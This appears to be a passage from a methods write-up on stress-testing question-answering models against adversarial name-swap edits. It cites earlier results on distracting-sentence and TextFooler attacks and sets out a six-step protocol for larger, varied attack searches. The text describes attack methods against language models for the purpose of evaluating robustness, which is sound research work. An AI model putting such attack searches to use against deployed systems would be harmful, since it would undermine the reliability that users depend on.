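Jia and Liang gave an early warning against testing a model only on the attack it was trained on. They trained a reading-comprehension model on passages with a distracting sentence at the end, and its F1 score under that attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then moved the sentence to the beginning and changed the set of fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2%, hardly better than the original model's 34.3%. Jia and Liang concluded that it had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

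A retest of a model trained on name swaps should therefore change the names, the budget and the search:

1. **Reserve test material before training.** Set aside questions from separate articles and a pool of names that training will not use. Prepare a smaller set of edits that use names from the passage, with correct answers written by a person.
2. **Monitor training with a stronger attack.** *Fast is better than free* recommends checking a small batch of training examples with a multi-step attack after each pass through the data, and stopping early if robustness suddenly drops. For name swaps, a search with several steps and a larger η could do the same job.
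3. **Search again with a larger budget.** Run new searches on both the original and the retrained model instead of replaying old edits. Plot success against η for both. At η = 1,024, with b = 5 and ρ = 6, a search needs at most 26,624 evaluations per question, so 300 questions would take about 22 hours at 100 evaluations a second. If the retrained model's curve is still rising, report its last value as a lower bound on the share of questions a search can break, after removing invalid edits.
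4. **Use a different search as well.** Ivgi and Berant trained a model on edits from TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most important words first. On film reviews, its robust accuracy against TextFooler rose from 70.2% to 77.5%, but against their own search it rose only from 49.9% to 52.5%, and against random edits it fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. For names, the second search could try every single replacement in the pool, or begin with the names that the model seems to ignore. Count a question as broken if either search finds a valid edit.
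5. **Inspect the successful edits afresh.** Use separate samples for the original and retrained models.
6. **Measure ordinary accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.** Include answerable questions in which an alias replaces the original name. If the retrained model declines more often, make the original model equally cautious and run the search on it again, to find out how much of the improvement comes from caution alone.
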